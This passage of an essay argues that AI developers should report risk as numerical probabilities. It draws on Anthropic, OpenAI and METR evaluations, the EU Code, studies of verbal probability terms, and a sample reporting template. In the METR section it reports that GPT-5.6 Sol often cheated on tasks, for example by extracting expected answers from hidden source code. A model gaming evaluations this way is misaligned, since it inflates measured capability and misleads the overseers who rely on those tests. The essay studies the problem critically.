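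The August report also covered an unreleased model called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models. Lower confidence should widen the posterior, but readers can't tell by how much if the report states only whether the model exceeds the threshold.

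METR did publish numbers for GPT-5.6 Sol, and they show how much a result can depend on a definition. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting the expected answer from hidden source code. The time horizon depends on how METR scores those attempts:

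| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon, hours | 95% confidence interval, hours |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 | 5–40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13–11,400 |
| Count as success | over 270 | none given |

Suppose a regulator had set a capability threshold of 40 hours. If we read the intervals as credible intervals, the probability that the model exceeds the threshold is 2.5% when cheating counts as failure. It is roughly 75% when METR excludes the cheating attempts, assuming log-normal errors below the central estimate. When cheating counts as success, the central estimate is almost seven times the threshold.

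Averaging these three probabilities would be a mistake because whether cheating counts depends partly on what the threshold is for. A threshold for honest software work might exclude it, while one for the ability to get past restrictions might include it. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Based on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it still judged that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also places the model below the High threshold, which is lower than Critical.

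The EU Code requires developers to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but lets them use any adequate format, such as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. They can answer "moderate" or give a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. Risk tiers must be measurable and based on model capabilities, and may also use risk estimates. The safety margin must allow for uncertainty, including how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. The discrepancy term in the harassment forecast serves this purpose. The Code sets no figure for the margin or for acceptable risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers choose their own level of acceptable risk but must do so in advance, so they can't adjust it just before a release.

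| Source | Judgement | Exceedance probability stated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Cannot rule out Critical | No |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Critical, with sufficient safeguards | No |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Treated as CB-1, below CB-2, low misalignment risk | No |
| METR, June 2026 | Below Critical for self-improvement | No, although it gives intervals for time horizons |
| EU Code | Developer decides whether risk is acceptable | Allowed but not required |

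### How readers understand words for probability

Readers understand words such as "unlikely" in very different ways. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent described a 1951 intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on this wording what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

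The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tries to prevent misreadings of its probability terms with a fixed scale. "Likely" means at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people to interpret sentences from an IPCC report. Their answers differed significantly from the scale, even when they could consult it.

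*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) repeated the work in 24 countries and 17 languages. People generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range next to the term brought their interpretations closer to the scale and helped them tell the terms apart.

Numerical definitions of probability terms help readers most when they appear beside the terms. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested 924 people on the scale that US intelligence agencies use. Their interpretations matched the scale 32% of the time without numbers and 66% of the time with the range in brackets after each term. Putting the numbers in a separate table or a pop-up note did not help much. A developer who defines "low risk" only in an appendix should therefore expect many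 readers to miss the definition.

*Communicating environmental risks* (Harris and Corner, 2011) found that people assigned a higher probability to the same phrase when it described a more severe outcome. If this carries over to AI, readers may take "a low risk of catastrophe" to mean a higher probability than "a low risk of rude replies". These experiments tested climate, intelligence and other forecasts, so the size of the effect for AI safety reports is unknown.

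Even a well-understood scale can be too coarse for a decision. The 30% probability for harassment counts as "unlikely" on the IPCC scale, yet it is about six times the 4.8% cut-off. A probability of 3% also counts as "unlikely", but it is low enough to clear the model.

### A reporting template

A useful report gives readers enough information to recalculate the probability and check it later. The template below uses the harassment forecast for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies. The threshold and cut-off are illustrative, and OpenAI set neither.

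| Item | Entry for harassment |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of GPT-5.4 Thinking's replies that count as harassment, days 7 to 21 after release, in ChatGPT conversations whose users allow this use of their data; no business accounts, API traffic or attachments |
| Harm threshold | 50 |
| Data | About 73 harmful replies in 200,000 replays of GPT-5.2 conversations (the number of replays is an assumption) |
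| Grader error | Not included; "harassment" means that the AI grader labelled the reply as harassment |
| Prior | Jeffreys for sampling error alone; with discrepancy, a log-normal distribution centred on the forecast, with its width taken from earlier forecast errors |
| Posterior quantiles, sampling error only | 5%: 30; 50%: 37; 95%: 44 |
| Posterior quantiles, with discrepancy | 5%: 12; 25%: 23; 50%: 37; 75%: 57; 95%: 108 |
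| Exceedance probability, sampling error only | 0.2% |
| Exceedance probability, with discrepancy | About 30% |
| Sensitivity | 50% after correcting for past forecasts that were too low; about 55% from the previous model's rate; almost unchanged with a heavier-tailed distribution |
| Track record | 18 forecasts over two launches, typically wrong by a factor of nearly two; harassment was 1.8 and 1.9 times the forecast |
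| Action cut-off | 4.8%, which treats a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm; break-even ratio 2.3 |
| Who set the cut-off, and when | Illustrative here; a real report should name the person or body and give a date before the results |
| Decision | Restrict the model, or make the forecast more accurate before release |
| Outcome, added later | 63.4, above the threshold |

The report should give the two exceedance probabilities together. A reader who saw only the 0.2% would think the model was almost certainly within the limit, and one who saw only the 30% might think that more replays would settle the question. The entry for grader error is the weakest part of this example. Before relying on the 30%, a developer should have people label a sample of the replies and include the grader's error rates in the posterior.

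The template doesn't show whether every assumption is reasonable, so the developer could attach the earlier table of conditions for trusting a posterior, with the result of each test. If a model has several harm thresholds, the developer needs a separate template for each, and should also state the probability that at least one is exceeded. For ten independent harms, each with a 4% probability of exceeding its threshold, that probability is 34%.

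### False confidence and strategic reporting

Numerical estimates let readers see how much a result depends on the analysts' assumptions. In the harassment example, defensible choices about the forecast give probabilities from about 30% to 55%, and ignoring the discrepancy gives 0.2%. This spread gives some support to critics who worry that a figure such as 30% looks more certain than it is. But a report of "low risk" could cover several of these results, and readers would not know that the assumptions mattered so much.

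Evidence also suggests that forecasters' precision is informative. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analyzes almost 900,000 forecasts of world events. Rounding the forecasts to a few broad categories, similar to those that verbal terms describe, consistently made them less accurate. Many of the questions had answers within months, so the result applies better to harassment rates than to the risk of a biological attack.

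Stating the uncertainty doesn't seem to reduce trust much. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, found that a numerical range reduced readers' trust only slightly, while a vague verbal statement reduced it more. This doesn't show that readers would use the range correctly, and a careless reader could still remember only the central figure.

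Strategic reporting is a harder problem. A developer who can release a model only if the reported probability of exceeding the threshold is below 4.8% has a reason to look for a method that gives 4.7%. The developer could choose a favourable prior, decide after seeing the results that a miss is only 10 times as bad as a false alarm, or run several tests and publish only the best result. Under the earlier guard band, a model with a harm rate exactly at a threshold of 5 in 10,000 has a 4% chance of passing a single test of 10,000 outputs, but a 19% chance of passing at least one of five such independent tests.

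Registering the method and the cut-off before testing would prevent much of this, as long as the developer also reports every test. Publishing the counts would let outsiders recalculate the result with other priors. Independent evaluation also helps, but how much depends on its terms. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that allowed OpenAI to block conclusions based on non-public information. OpenAI's review changed none of METR's conclusions, according to METR, but METR also says the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

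The best reason to report probabilities as numbers is that people can check them against outcomes. If a developer reports a 4% exceedance probability for each of 20 models and three turn out to exceed their thresholds, the estimates look too optimistic. If they were right and the cases were independent, the chance of three or more exceedances would be only about 4%. Nobody could do a similar calculation for 20 statements of "low risk", because a harmful outcome doesn't contradict any of them. Building a record of forecasts and outcomes would take years, although forecasting many kinds of harm at each launch would speed it up.

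Scoring won't improve estimates of catastrophic harm in the same way, because it would require waiting for many catastrophes. Even so, a range such as "between 0.1% and 5%" is more informative than "low". It shows that the experts' lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of 50 and fall on either side of a 4.8% cut-off. If a developer can't defend even a range that wide, the evidence can't support a numerical cut-off, and the developer would have to decide on other grounds, such as who bears the burden of proof.
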